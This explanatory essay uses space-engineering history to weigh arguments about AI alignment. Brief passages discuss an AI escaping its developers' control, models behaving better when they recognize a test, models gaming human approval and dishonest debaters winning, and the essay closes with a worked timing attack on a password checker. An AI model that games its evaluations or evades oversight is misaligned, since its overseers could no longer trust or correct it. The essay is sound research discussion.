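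Mars Polar Lander and the two small probes it carried disappeared on 3 December. Most probably, the jolt of its legs unfolding produced a false signal that it had landed, and its computer shut down the engines at a height of about 130 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*. The software specification had not required the program to discard such signals, so three teams working from it might all have made the same omission. A full test of the lander should have exposed the problem, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly during the test, and nobody repeated it after correcting the wiring.

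As with Mars Observer, engineers could have found both faults on the ground. The assessment team blamed inexperienced managers and too little money, and judged the project underfunded by at least 30 per cent. The orbiter and lander together had cost about $190 million, slightly less than Pathfinder alone.

The polar lander also repeated an earlier mistake. In 1993 the Mars Observer board said that a spacecraft should keep transmitting during critical events. Six years later NASA sent a lander to Mars that could not transmit during its descent, so nobody can be sure why it crashed. The assessment team called the lack of transmission a major mistake, partly because it deprived later missions of the information. NASA failed to apply the lesson even though it had experts, written findings and years to act on them.

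NASA did better after 1999. It cancelled the lander it had planned for 2001 and later used the hardware for Phoenix, which landed successfully in 2008. It put one director in charge of the Mars programme, as the assessment team had recommended, and its later landers transmitted during descent. The team also wanted engineers to test spacecraft as they would fly them, and to arrange their work so that no single human mistake could destroy a mission.

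NASA has also landed on Mars with new designs that worked the first time. Viking 1 was its first attempt to land there, Pathfinder was its first landing there on airbags, and in 2012 Curiosity was the first rover lowered to the surface on cables from a hovering rocket platform. Each design faced conditions that nobody could fully reproduce on Earth, so Mars Observer's failure doesn't show that careful engineers should expect to fail the first time. But NASA's engineers had reliable physics and a clear idea of what the machine had to do, and Yudkowsky denies that AI developers have either.

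### Whether there is a second mission

Yudkowsky is most concerned with failures that humanity cannot recover from, and he accepts that losing a probe is not one. He says Mars Observer was a single try for the managers and scientists who had staked part of their careers on it, but not for humanity. NASA could improve because after each loss it still had investigators, spare parts to examine, other spacecraft to fly, and another chance to launch about 26 months later.

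Whether humanity would get a second attempt at AI depends on how bad the first failure was. If an AI escaped its developers' control and did serious but limited damage, people could investigate and might learn as much as NASA did from its 1999 failures. In MIRI's scenario, nobody would be left to investigate. The history of Mars missions can't show which outcome is more likely, but it shows that much of NASA's knowledge came from failures during missions, after ground testing had ended.

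It also suggests how much confidence a good record can justify. If each mission had a one-in-four chance of failing, there would still be about a one-in-thirteen chance of nine successes in a row. A space agency can accept that uncertainty because it is risking a machine. If one failure could kill everyone, the record would have to be far longer and come from systems similar enough to the dangerous one for the results to carry over.

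The assessment team's lesson "If not ready—do not launch" applies even more strongly when failure is final. The team acknowledged that missing a launch date is serious, since the next one is more than two years away, but thought launching unprepared was worse. Yudkowsky makes a more extreme version of this argument. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to build a contagious virus that makes people immortal. The engineer would refuse, because those methods can only make a well-understood idea work reliably, and nobody has one for such a virus. He puts superintelligence built with present methods in the same category.

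NASA could postpone a launch without worrying that someone else would launch the same unready spacecraft, but an AI company that waits can't be sure a competitor won't deploy an equally unready system.

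## Rocket engines and launchers developed through repeated failure

Rocket engineers can test their work to destruction far more easily than Mars probe teams can. They can bolt an engine to a stand, run it until it breaks and examine the pieces. Soares used rockets only to argue that advanced AI will be hard to make safe, but the history of rocketry also shows how engineers dealt with a similar difficulty.

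Soares compared rockets with airplanes to answer people who think that "it's all just AI". They expect the work that stops self-driving cars from crashing to also produce the methods needed for systems that surpass human performance, so they see no need to start on those systems now. He argued that general AI will be under greater stress than narrow AI, as a rocket is under greater stress than an airplane. If so, safety methods that are good enough for narrow AI may not be good enough for general AI.

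Rockets fail far more often than airplanes. In 2025, two or three percent of the more than 300 orbital launch attempts failed, while roughly one airline flight in five million ended in a fatal accident. A launch was about a hundred thousand times as likely to fail as a flight was to have a fatal accident, although these figures measure different things, since most failed launches hurt nobody.

Stress probably explains only part of this gap. Airlines make more flights in a day than rockets have made to orbit since 1957, so aircraft designers have had far more experience to learn from. SpaceX's Falcon 9, which has flown more than 500 times, fails on well under 1 per cent of its launches. Its failure rate is several times lower than the average rocket's but still thousands of times higher than an airliner's. Looking at a single engine whose builders were already experienced helps separate the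 effects of stress from those of inexperience.

### Bombs in the F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Each produced 1.5 million pounds of thrust by burning kerosene with liquid oxygen. The two liquids entered the combustion chamber through the injector, a metal plate about a metre across with 3,700 holes for fuel and 2,600 for oxygen.

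The F-1 engine's worst problem was combustion instability. A small pressure wave in the chamber can make the propellants burn faster in some places than in others. If the extra burning comes at the right moment, it strengthens the wave, which disturbs the burning even more. In the F-1, the waves usually spun around the chamber about 500 times a second. Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, report pressure swings of 150 per cent of the chamber's average pressure with one early injector and 400 per cent with another. Once such an oscillation began, it continued until someone cut off the propellants.

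Rocketdyne, the company that built the F-1, began with injectors based on its smaller engines. Of the 44 full-size injector tests it ran up to May 1960, 20 became unstable without any deliberate disturbance. The company then tried designs based on its H-1 engine, which had been more stable. NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023) recounts that everyone involved eventually agreed that the H-1 injector could not be scaled up. The F-1 differed in too many ways at once, including a much wider chamber and higher pressure.

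This supports Soares's analogy better than the accident statistics do, because the same company used the same fuel and a design with a good record, and the design stopped working when the engine became more powerful. Besides the instability, the pumps that fed the F-1 failed 11 times during development, and nine of those failures were explosions.

On 28 June 1962 instability destroyed an entire engine, and Rocketdyne lost two more over the following months. Wernher von Braun, whose NASA centre was developing the Saturn V, wrote in November that ten years of research had not produced an adequate understanding of the combustion process. Droplets formed, evaporated, mixed and burned in turbulent gas, and each step affected the others. Designers had no reliable rules for preventing instability, so they used what von Braun called "almost a completely empirical approach". He did not recommend it,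 because it was slow and expensive and a cure for one engine usually failed on another. In January 1963 a senior NASA official, D. Brainerd Holmes, asked whether it was time to start on a backup.

Even testing was difficult, because an engine could run smoothly many times before becoming unstable. If this happened once in 500 firings, engineers who ran 100 firings would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would need about 1,500 firings without trouble to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than one in 500. Even at that rate, about one Saturn V in a hundred would have had an unstable engine, because each rocket had five engines.

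Engineers solved this problem by triggering the instability deliberately. They put a small bomb, containing less than a gram of explosive powder, inside the chamber and set it off within about a second of the engine reaching full power. The blast caused a brief pressure disturbance about as large as the chamber's normal pressure, and instruments recorded how long it took to die away. Spencer (1997), in *combustion instability*, a series of posts to an online space forum, explains that an engine that recovers quickly from a substantial explosion is unlikely to become unstable in use. Without the bombs, Rocketdyne would have run hundreds more tests just to collect statistics.

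In October 1962 Rocketdyne and NASA began Project First, an all-out effort to make the engine stable. None of the first three injectors they tried recovered from disturbances. Widening the fuel holes helped. With holes of about 7 millimetres instead of 4, one injector recovered in an average of 420 milliseconds, and with holes of about 9 millimetres it took 200, although individual results varied widely. Wider holes produced larger, slower drops of fuel that took longer to evaporate, so more of the burning happened away from the injector, where it was less likely to feed the waves.

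The engineers also fitted the injector with baffles, metal dividers that split its face into compartments. At first the injector with baffles became unstable more often than the one without, but its oscillations were weaker and less likely to damage the engine. Rocketdyne accepted some loss of performance and kept the baffles. No injector without them ever recovered from a bomb. Later, tilting the jets of oxygen away from the baffles reduced recovery times from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13. Oefelein and Yang consider this change the main reason for the next version's excellent stability.

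The whole programme took about 3,200 full-scale tests, 2,000 of them during Project First. Engineers tried 14 patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles. NASA approved the injector for flight in January 1965, and the engine qualified to carry astronauts in September 1966. A year later Rocketdyne's William Brennan admitted that the causes of the instability were "still not completely understood", but no F-1 failed on any of the Saturn V's 13 flights.

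Theory still helped the engineers choose what to try, but they found out whether it worked by firing engines. Researchers at Princeton had studied how the position of the burning affected the waves, and their work helped explain why wider fuel holes might be useful. NASA even sent engineers to Rome to consult one of these researchers, Luigi Crocco, during his sabbatical. If the engineers had waited until they understood combustion instability, the Moon landing would not have happened when it did.

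AI developers do something similar to bomb testing when they provoke a model into misbehaving instead of waiting for it to misbehave in ordinary use. The method is less reliable for AI because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, while an engine responds to a pressure wave the same way whatever caused it.

### Falcon 1 and Starship

SpaceX extended this method from ground tests to launches. Its first rocket, the small Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit. In March 2006 a fuel leak caused a fire, and the engine shut down about half a minute after lift-off. A year later, sloshing propellant sent the second stage out of control. In August 2008 the first stage bumped into the second just after they separated.

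The engineers did not foresee the third failure because its cause had not shown up in ground tests. The rocket's new engine kept producing a little thrust for a moment after it shut down. Air pressure masked this at sea level, but near space the thrust was strong enough to drive one stage into the other. SpaceX lengthened the pause before separation and reached orbit eight weeks later, on 28 September 2008. Elon Musk, who runs the company, has said it could not have survived a fourth failure.

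SpaceX had far more money when it first launched Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, on 20 April 2023. Several engines failed, the rocket began to tumble, and it exploded about four minutes after lift-off. The exhaust also tore up the concrete under the launch pad. SpaceX had expected the concrete to survive one launch because it had survived a test firing, but that test used only about half thrust. The company was building a water-cooled steel plate to protect the pad but launched before the plate was ready.

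The next flights went further. In November 2023 the two stages separated, then both exploded. In March 2024 the upper stage, which SpaceX calls the ship, came close to orbital speed but broke up as it fell back into the atmosphere. That June both stages came down under control, and in October the launch tower caught the returning first stage in its mechanical arms. SpaceX then redesigned the ship and, despite the old design's successes, lost the new version on three flights in a row in early 2025.

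SpaceX moved to a third version of Starship in 2026. *SpaceX targets July 16 for Starship Flight 13, reveals what went wrong* (Dinner, 2026) described that version's first launch, Flight 12, as mostly successful. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, still investigated the flight as a mishap. The FAA closed the investigation before the next attempt, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026). Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) reported that on 24 July the Flight 13 booster reached its target off the Texas coast but hit the water hard.

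Starship first reached orbit on Flight 14, on 28 September 2026, eighteen years to the day after Falcon 1 did. But an engine shut down early and cut the mission short, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026). On Flight 15, in November, the tower caught a returning ship for the first time, after more than 22 hours in flight (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico and, according to the summary of PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026), exploded. At the start of December, Lausson expected Flight 16 before the end of the month (*Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*, 2026).

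SpaceX deliberately aimed many of Starship's earlier flights just short of orbit, so that a ship that stopped working would fall into the ocean instead of circling the Earth and coming down somewhere unpredictable. It would therefore be misleading to say that Starship needed 14 attempts to reach orbit. On Flight 15, SpaceX planned to bring the ship back to the launch site only after checking that the systems needed for landing were working. SpaceX could learn from failures because it limited the harm they could do, though debris from two of the 2025 failures still forced airliners to change course.

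### Yudkowsky's remark about Starship

After the first Starship exploded, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that someone whose most powerful rocket doesn't reach orbit and land safely on its first flight may be great at running a rocket company, but isn't qualified to run a company building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He added, "Neither is any other human. Shut it down."

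Many readers thought he was criticizing Musk for a failed test. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, replied that Musk's plans had never depended on succeeding the first time, and that rocket builders can learn from a failure. The investor Paul Graham objected that the two cases had completely different tradeoffs between risk and reward.

Yudkowsky agreed that Musk should not have tried to make the first launch perfect, but argued that a species able to rush out a superintelligence and have it work the first time would find Starship so easy that its first launch would also succeed. Humans aren't that capable, so they should not expect to manage the harder task.

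Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, tried to explain why the message failed. Yudkowsky had assumed everyone would find it absurd to criticize SpaceX over a test flight and so would look for another meaning, but few people on Twitter did. Mowshowitz understood the intended point at once, yet still reacted much as Graham and Ladish had. He concluded that a writer has to consider how people will react to a sentence as well as whether it is literally true.

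The argument has problems even when read as Yudkowsky intended. SpaceX was not trying to avoid failure at any cost, so its failure is weak evidence of what it could have done if it had tried. One reader who replied to Mowshowitz accepted, for the sake of argument, that aligning a powerful AI was exactly as hard as launching a rocket with twice the thrust of any before it and having it fly correctly the first time. The key question is then how much more it costs to succeed without a failed launch. Developers can manage if it adds 10 per cent to the budget, but they face a hard political problem if it multiplies the budget by ten. The explosion showed that avoiding failure would have cost SpaceX something, but not how much.

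Another reader thought this too optimistic, because each further reduction in the risk of failure might cost far more than the last. The history of large rockets supports the first reader. The Saturn V flew successfully on its first launch, in November 1967. So did the Space Shuttle in 1981, with two astronauts aboard, and NASA's Space Launch System in 2022, after 11 years and more than $20 billion. People can make a large new rocket work the first time if they will pay for it. Yudkowsky's imaginary species might also have exploding rockets, since engineers who find one kind of rocket easy are likely to attempt a harder one.

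But all of these rockets had been through testing before they first flew. The Saturn V worked partly because so many F-1 engines had already failed on the ground. The reader who raised the question of cost distinguished between having no second chance if the final attempt fails and having no chance to experiment beforehand. The remark about Starship blurs this distinction. The Saturn V's builders did not want to lose the rocket on its first flight, but they had thousands of opportunities to learn before then.

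Mowshowitz drew a narrower conclusion that is easier to defend. SpaceX launched without proper protection for its pad because nobody wanted to wait, even though it was hardly in a race with anyone. AI companies have close competitors, so they will be under even more pressure to release systems before the systems are ready.

### When a failed test is unaffordable

Soares was right that engineers can't assume a safe design will remain safe under greater stress. The H-1 injector didn't work in the F-1, and concrete that survived half thrust broke up at full thrust. But the same history counts strongly against the idea that people must solve a hard engineering problem on paper before they build anything. Rocketdyne never fully understood combustion instability, yet it built an engine that did not fail in flight. The engineers already had a sound theory of orbits, so this is evidence about building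 engines, not about navigating to the Moon.

Yudkowsky answers that trial and error is acceptable only when people can survive the errors. He compared AI developers to a blind man who wants to drive. The law can forbid him to drive until he passes an eye test, even though it can't make him pass one. If developers can't make a superintelligence safe without several failures, and one failure could kill everyone, then their lack of any other way to learn is a reason to stop them. The argument is sound if one failure could in fact kill everyone, but rockets provide no evidence for that, because every explosion at Rocketdyne left people alive to build the next engine.

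The F-1 bears on whether AI developers could learn enough from weaker systems first. Its designers could not just copy a smaller engine, but they learned a good deal from smaller-scale tests. They had already used bombs to test the smaller H-1 engine, and further H-1 tests helped confirm that wider fuel holes improved stability. They also watched propellants burn in small models of the chamber with transparent walls. The methods of finding faults transferred better than the designs, which gives AI researchers a reason to develop such methods now.

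Even so, Rocketdyne settled the matter by testing full-size engines at full thrust, which it could do because failures were confined to the test stand. To copy this last step, an AI developer would have to test a system as capable as the one it planned to release, in an environment the system could not escape.

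## The imagined Moon rocket and whether theory must come first

When Rocketdyne's engineers were trying to stop the F-1 engine from blowing up, physicists had long since settled what path would take a rocket to the Moon. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a 2018 MIRI dialogue about aiming rockets, Yudkowsky imagined a world without that knowledge. Its people build good aircraft and have aimed cannon since the sixteenth century, but they have no calculus or laws of motion and think the Sun goes round the Earth.

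The two speakers are Alfonso, who knows about aircraft, and Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares MIRI's initials. Newspapers in their world report fears that someone will attack cities with spaceplanes or that evil spirits will take over the machines. Beth worries instead that nobody can say where to point a rocket so that it ends up at the Moon. Until somebody can, she thinks it hardly matters whether Google or North Korea launches it.

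Alfonso thinks pilots will reach the Moon by keeping it in view and steering back whenever they drift off course. When Beth says that pointing at the Moon won't work, he suggests pointing at where it will be on the day of arrival. She asks him what path his rocket would follow, and he replies that it goes from the Earth to the Moon. She asks for the path of a simplified rocket, and he says he doesn't believe in designing spaceplanes that way. Beth complains that such plans are too vague for anyone to show that they fail.

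### Beth's puzzles and MIRI's

Beth's institute studies imaginary cannonballs instead of designing rockets. Its "tiling positions" problem is how to fire a ball, on a perfectly round and airless Earth, so that it keeps circling and returning to its starting point. The problem stands for MIRI's work on tiling agents, which is about how an AI could justifiably trust a successor it builds, and that successor's own successors, to keep pursuing the same goal.

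Beth's colleagues also keep getting stuck when they try to work out a rocket's position from its changing acceleration, so they add up long lists of tiny arrows. They call this problem "logical undiscreteness", which most readers will recognize as calculus. The problem represents MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, which is about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has worked out yet, such as a claim about a very distant digit of pi.

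Alfonso mistakes both puzzles for design advice. He objects that nobody will fire a spaceplane from a cannon and that no crew will get lost for lack of smaller arrows. Beth agrees, but she works on cannonballs because mathematicians already have tools for them, and because anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy. She is alarmed that her institute can't solve it.

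She is much bolder about the odds. If an idea merely feels as though it might work, and nobody has convincingly explained how it would fail, she gives it roughly no chance of reaching the Moon. An idea that seems completely solid might deserve 85 per cent, in the best conditions. She says her institute is trying to get the chance of success above zero, not to raise it from 99 per cent to 100.

However, Beth doesn't think a theorem could guarantee where a real rocket will go, and she expects pilots to steer. She thinks that if mathematicians could prove a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, engineers might get a real one there by adding steering jets. But she doubts that steering can correct a badly wrong initial course, because fins may stop working high up and a rocket can't turn round as an airplane can.

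### Where to point the rocket

Newton solved Beth's cannonball problem in the 1680s. A ball dropped near the ground falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The Earth's surface curves, so it also falls away beneath anything travelling in a straight line, by 4.9 metres over the first 7.9 kilometres. A ball that covers 7.9 kilometres every second therefore falls just as fast as the ground curves away, and never gets any lower. Put as an equation, gravity g has to supply the acceleration v²/R that holds the ball on a circle of the Earth's radius, R:

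v = √(gR) = √(9.81 × 6,371,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

The ball circles the Earth every 84 minutes. On its way to the Moon, Apollo 11 also first orbited the Earth, 103 nautical miles up and at nearly the ball's speed, and then fired its engine again to leave.

The Moon moves at about 1.02 kilometres per second, so during a three-day flight it travels about 265,000 kilometres, or 76 times its own diameter. A rocket pointed straight at the Moon at launch will miss by a huge distance. Beth compares launching on a half-formed idea to firing at random. Ignoring the Moon's gravity, a rocket fired in a random direction has about one chance in 200,000 of hitting it, so her "roughly 0%" is fair for a random shot.

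Alfonso's second idea, aiming at where the Moon will be, is much better than Beth allows, although it fails too. A rocket fired straight up from the equator keeps the sideways speed of the spinning ground, about 465 metres per second. That alone would carry it roughly 30,000 kilometres off target, or eight to nine Moon diameters. But people with plenty of rockets and a good way to track them could measure the miss and correct their aim by that amount next time. Gunners did something similar with cannon long before Newton.

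Unlike gunners' tables, Newton's theory gave people a reason to expect a rule learned near the ground to hold in the sky. He proposed that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is, so it should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.81/60², or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. Its actual acceleration is v²/r = 1,022²/384,400,000, which is also about 0.0027. Newton could therefore check his theory far beyond the range of any cannon, centuries before anyone flew to the Moon.

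In AI terms, he had found reason to expect his theory to transfer. Alignment researchers would like a theory that fits today's models and also applies to far more capable ones, but they have nothing like the Moon to check it against, because nobody can observe a superintelligence from a safe distance before building one.

### Early misses and small corrections

Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, and the Soviet probe Luna 2 struck the Moon in 1959. Engineers had long had the theory they needed to aim at the Moon, but most of their early launches failed. NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018), a chronicle of deep-space missions, lists 17 launches aimed at the Moon by the end of 1960. Only Luna 2 and Luna 3, which photographed the far side, did what their builders wanted.

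The other 15 failed for practical reasons, not because anyone had the wrong theory of orbits. Rockets shook themselves apart, a pump's gearbox broke, and a wire snapped. Luna 1 missed after an error with a ground antenna that sent guidance signals to the rocket. According to Astronomy's *Jan. 2, 1959* (2026), the antenna was pointing two degrees off. The nearest thing to a mathematical mistake in those years came in 1962, when NASA lost Mariner I on its way to Venus. Its guidance program was missing a bar over one symbol, and a guidance antenna had also malfunctioned.

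The table gives some of the launches that left the atmosphere, with figures from NASA.

| Probe | Launch | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer III | December 1958 | Engine stopped 4 seconds early | Fell back from 102,000 km |
| Luna 1 | January 1959 | 175 m/s too fast | Missed by about 6,400 km |
| Pioneer IV | March 1959 | A stage cut off late | Passed at 60,000 km instead of 32,000 km |
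| Luna 2 | September 1959 | None | Hit the Moon |
| Unnamed Soviet probe | April 1960 | 110 m/s too slow | Fell back from 200,000 km |
| Ranger III | January 1962 | Too fast, then a wrong correction | Missed by 36,793 km |
| Ranger V | October 1962 | Lost power before any correction | Missed by 724 km |

Getting to the Moon takes a speed of about 11,000 metres per second. The Soviet probe of April 1960 was only 1 per cent too slow, and it got little more than halfway. With so little room for error, Beth is right to ask for a worked-out path. But her 85 per cent looks generous, because only 2 of these 17 launches (12 per cent) succeeded, even though the theory behind them was solid. Even if alignment researchers had a theory as solid as Newton's, their first critical try could still fail because of a fault as simple as a broken wire.

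The Ranger probes support Beth's view of steering. NASA built them to photograph the Moon before crashing into it, and gave the later ones a small engine for correcting their course. Drew Ex Machina (2021) reports that the version introduced after Ranger V could change its speed by 60 metres per second, a third more than its predecessor, so Ranger III's limit was about 45 metres per second. Faulty transistors in the rocket's guidance system put Ranger III too far off course for its engine to correct. Controllers commanded a correction anyway, but the probe turned the wrong way and missed the Moon by more than ten times the Moon's width.

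Apollo 11 left on a good course and needed very little steering. NASA's *Post Launch Mission Operation Report* (1969) lists four planned corrections on the way out, of which the crew made only the second. Controllers skipped the first because the error was small and would grow only slightly if they waited, and the last two were unnecessary. The second correction changed the ship's speed by 6.4 metres per second, about 0.2 per cent of the 3,182 metres per second that the engine had added to send it towards the Moon. This lowered its closest approach from about 180 nautical miles to about 60.

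The astronauts still had to steer at the end. Their lander began its descent about four nautical miles further along than planned and was heading for a crater full of boulders, so they flew past it by hand. Apollo's planners also relied on experience from earlier flights, not just computed paths, according to the history reproduced in American Spacecraft's *To Land on the Moon*. For example, Apollo 8's crew had needed only 2 of the 10 scheduled onboard navigation sessions.

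### Steam engines and thermodynamics

Engineers don't always have the theory first. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and mine owners used engines like it for decades to pump out water. In the 1760s James Watt, repairing a model of one, noticed how much steam went into reheating the cylinder at every stroke. He added a separate chamber for condensing the steam, which saved a lot of coal. Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first general theory of such engines until 1824, and he complained that people were still improving them almost by chance.

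Carnot showed that the temperatures between which an engine works set a limit on its efficiency. In the form that later physicists gave to his result, the limit is:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100°C and condenses it at 30°C can never turn more than about 19 per cent of the heat into work. No amount of tinkering could have proved that. But Carnot was studying machines that already drained mines and drove factories, and without them he would have had little reason to ask the question.

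Practice could come before theory with steam engines because even a bad one pumps water. Owners could measure how much coal an engine burned and see that a slightly better one saved money, so inventors could improve engines a little at a time. A Moon rocket that reaches nine-tenths of the necessary speed falls back to Earth, but its builders can still learn how far it got and why it stopped, as the Soviet and American teams did.

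Today's AI systems are like the steam engine in this respect. A model that usually does what its users intend is useful and sells, and its developers can see whether the next version does better. MIRI expects this to stop being true at the first critical try, when a nearly aligned system may be as deadly as one that isn't aligned at all. We can't tell from Newcomen's engine or Luna 2 whether MIRI is right.

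### What readers objected to

The dialogue drew a long discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write. Some readers finally understood what MIRI was doing. One had assumed that MIRI studied tiling because it expected AI systems to fail at exactly that problem, and now saw that such puzzles were attempts to find gaps in basic theory. Another became less convinced of MIRI's research, partly because real AI researchers seemed likely to be much more competent than Alfonso.

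A long review from January 2020 praised the analogy but complained that it was set up to favour MIRI. Beth keeps making claims that sound strange to Alfonso but that every reader knows to be true. We know that calculus exists and that the cannonball problem leads to orbits, but not whether alignment has a comparable theory or whether tiling agents would lead to it. MIRI researchers published a partial solution to logical uncertainty in 2016, and so far it hasn't led to a method of aligning an AI. That doesn't prove them wrong, since calculus didn't take anyone to the Moon for centuries either, but the dialogue can't be evidence that they were right.

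The same reviewer found what seems a more serious gap in the comparison. Someone who understands orbits has nearly all the theory needed to reach the Moon, because engineers can set a rocket's speed and direction. A theory of how a superintelligent AI reasons wouldn't be enough for its builders to give it the goals they want. The reviewer could not say what the builders would set instead of speed and direction.

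Other readers noticed that nothing in the dialogue makes a miss fatal, and one of them wrote extra lines that add this danger. In them, Alfonso says that early airplanes crashed often and people learned from the crashes. Beth answers that the first rocket to fly very high and miss will destroy the Earth, the Moon and the Sun, and Alfonso tells her that her analogy is getting strained.

A defender replied that an analogy only has to match its subject in the respects being compared. The rocket analogy describes a kind of work, and MIRI argues elsewhere that AI must go right the first time. Another defender said that Yudkowsky meant to illustrate the kind of difficulty more than the amount, and that nobody in Beth's position could tell whether the solution was 4 years away or 20.

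This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves the dialogue with a modest conclusion. If a miss only destroys a rocket, Alfonso's plan to launch and learn is a good one, and Beth's institute might do better to track his failures than to study cannonballs. The dialogue can persuade a reader that people may be missing something basic about alignment. The further conclusion that they must find it before building the machine depends on MIRI's separate argument about the first critical try.

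One reader saw the Moon landings as a reason for hope, writing that humanity had hit the Moon with its second spacecraft and landed people there on the first attempt. Luna 2 was the Soviet Union's sixth attempt to hit the Moon, but he was right about the astronauts, and like Carlsmith he acknowledged the practice that came first. Another reader answered that the comparison fails if an AI improves itself. Engineers could model a Saturn V in advance because every part kept the same function throughout the flight. A self-improving AI would be more like a rocket that used its exhaust to melt down and rebuild its own parts in flight.

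### Irving's case for more theory

Geoffrey Irving made a different argument for theory in 2026, after years of experimental work. He researched safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute before cofounding Resolution, an alignment research organisation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said AI companies do hardly any alignment theory because people in machine learning have made progress for decades by trying things and seeing what works.

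Irving thinks this habit may mislead developers once models surpass people, because all their evidence comes from systems that people can still supervise. At DeepMind in about 2022, he worked on a chatbot called Sparrow that had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but would write horribly racist poems. The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models would generalize better. Irving agreed they might, but said developers shouldn't count on it as much as they do.

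His other example was the board game Go. If developers train a program against only one weak opponent, it learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. He expects something similar when people judge the work of a model that knows more than they do. The model will get better at winning their approval, but at some point that will no longer mean it is doing the task well.

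Since nobody can run experiments on a superintelligence yet, Irving wants researchers to approximate it in several ways. They can study the most capable models available, as the companies already do. They can also design small experiments that reproduce a problem expected later, or write a mathematical model of a system far more capable than its supervisors and work out whether a given training method would succeed. He said nobody can currently prove, even for a toy version, that the companies' methods of using AI to supervise AI would keep working.

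His best example began with an experiment. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the designers hope that honesty is the winning strategy. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, tested this with people arguing about physics problems. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules, then got stuck on another. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which didn't persuade the judge.

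Irving said this problem is easy to describe mathematically, but nobody has a good solution. The sequence is closer to Carnot's than to Newton's, because people ran the procedure, found a failure they couldn't remove by adjusting it, and then had something definite to make a theory about. It is also the kind of discussion Beth wants in the dialogue, where one person proposes a design and another can show exactly where it breaks.

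Irving thinks the companies' mixture of training, AI supervision and monitoring could work, though he calls it "very dicey". He disagrees with the fictional Beth, who thinks anything short of a rigorous account is hopeless. Resolution is betting on six areas at once, including agent foundations, the field MIRI's puzzles belong to. Irving doesn't expect all six to succeed.

His description of training does resemble her account of steering. A model that starts close enough to good behaviour might help its developers supervise it, and each round of training might then bring it closer still. One that starts too far away might get steadily worse. Alignment would then be a navigation problem like Apollo 11's, where a good departure left only small errors to correct. But in an October 2025 talk, described in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving said that alignment might instead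 be a security problem, with the AI as an adversary, and that nobody knows which it is. The rocket dialogue fits only the first possibility, because the Moon is not an adversary.

Irving also thinks theorists could now work much faster. It is easier to train AI systems to produce proofs than to train them in judgement, because a computer can check a proof. Resolution plans to rely heavily on proof-producing systems. A checked proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to make sure that the assumptions describe a real AI, and cryptographers have made mistakes at the equivalent step.

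Irving's best guess is that superintelligence will arrive within two or three years, though he accepts that it could take ten or twenty and hopes it does. He wants developers to slow down now, partly because the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, which would make them hard for competing companies to choose.

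## A proven password checker that leaks its password

A proof can be valid and still miss the weakness that matters. Yudkowsky gave an example in *AI safety mindset*, an essay on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. A programmer writes a program that requires a password before it takes a dangerous action. It answers "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to anything else. The programmer proves mathematically that the program can't take the action without the password and can't send any reply except "Yep" or "Nope".

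The builder protects the machine just as carefully. Its chip has passed inspection under a microscope for extra transistors that could invalidate the proof. The machine sits in a fortress, in a room with 12 locks, and explosives will destroy it if anyone breaks through the walls. Only one person knows the random 20-character password, and that person has bodyguards day and night. The machine's only connection to the outside is a network cable. A cryptographer tells the builder that the password will probably be easy to extract through the cable.

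### Guessing one letter at a time

Suppose the password consists of 20 letters from an alphabet of 26. The number of possible passwords is:

26²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁸

Trying every possible 20-letter password at a billion guesses per second would take about 630 billion years. But the program compares a guess with the password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts with the right letter. An attacker can try 26 guesses with different first letters, keep the one that gets the slowest reply, and move on to the second letter. Finding the whole password this way takes at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses.

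Network delays vary by much more than the time it takes to compare one letter, so the attacker has to repeat each guess and average the response times. Averaging n response times reduces the random error by a factor of √n. If delays typically vary by 100 microseconds and a correct letter adds 1 microsecond, a million repetitions reduce the error to 0.1 microseconds, small enough to reveal the right letter. The whole attack then takes 520 million attempts, or six days at a thousand per second.

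The builder can't believe this would work over the internet, and the doubt is more reasonable than the essay makes it seem. A modern chip can compare two letters in about a nanosecond. If a correct letter added only that much time, the attacker would need a million times as many repetitions, and six days would become about 16,000 years. The attacker would first have to find a less noisy connection or make the comparison slower. The cryptographer suggests overloading the machine to slow its replies.

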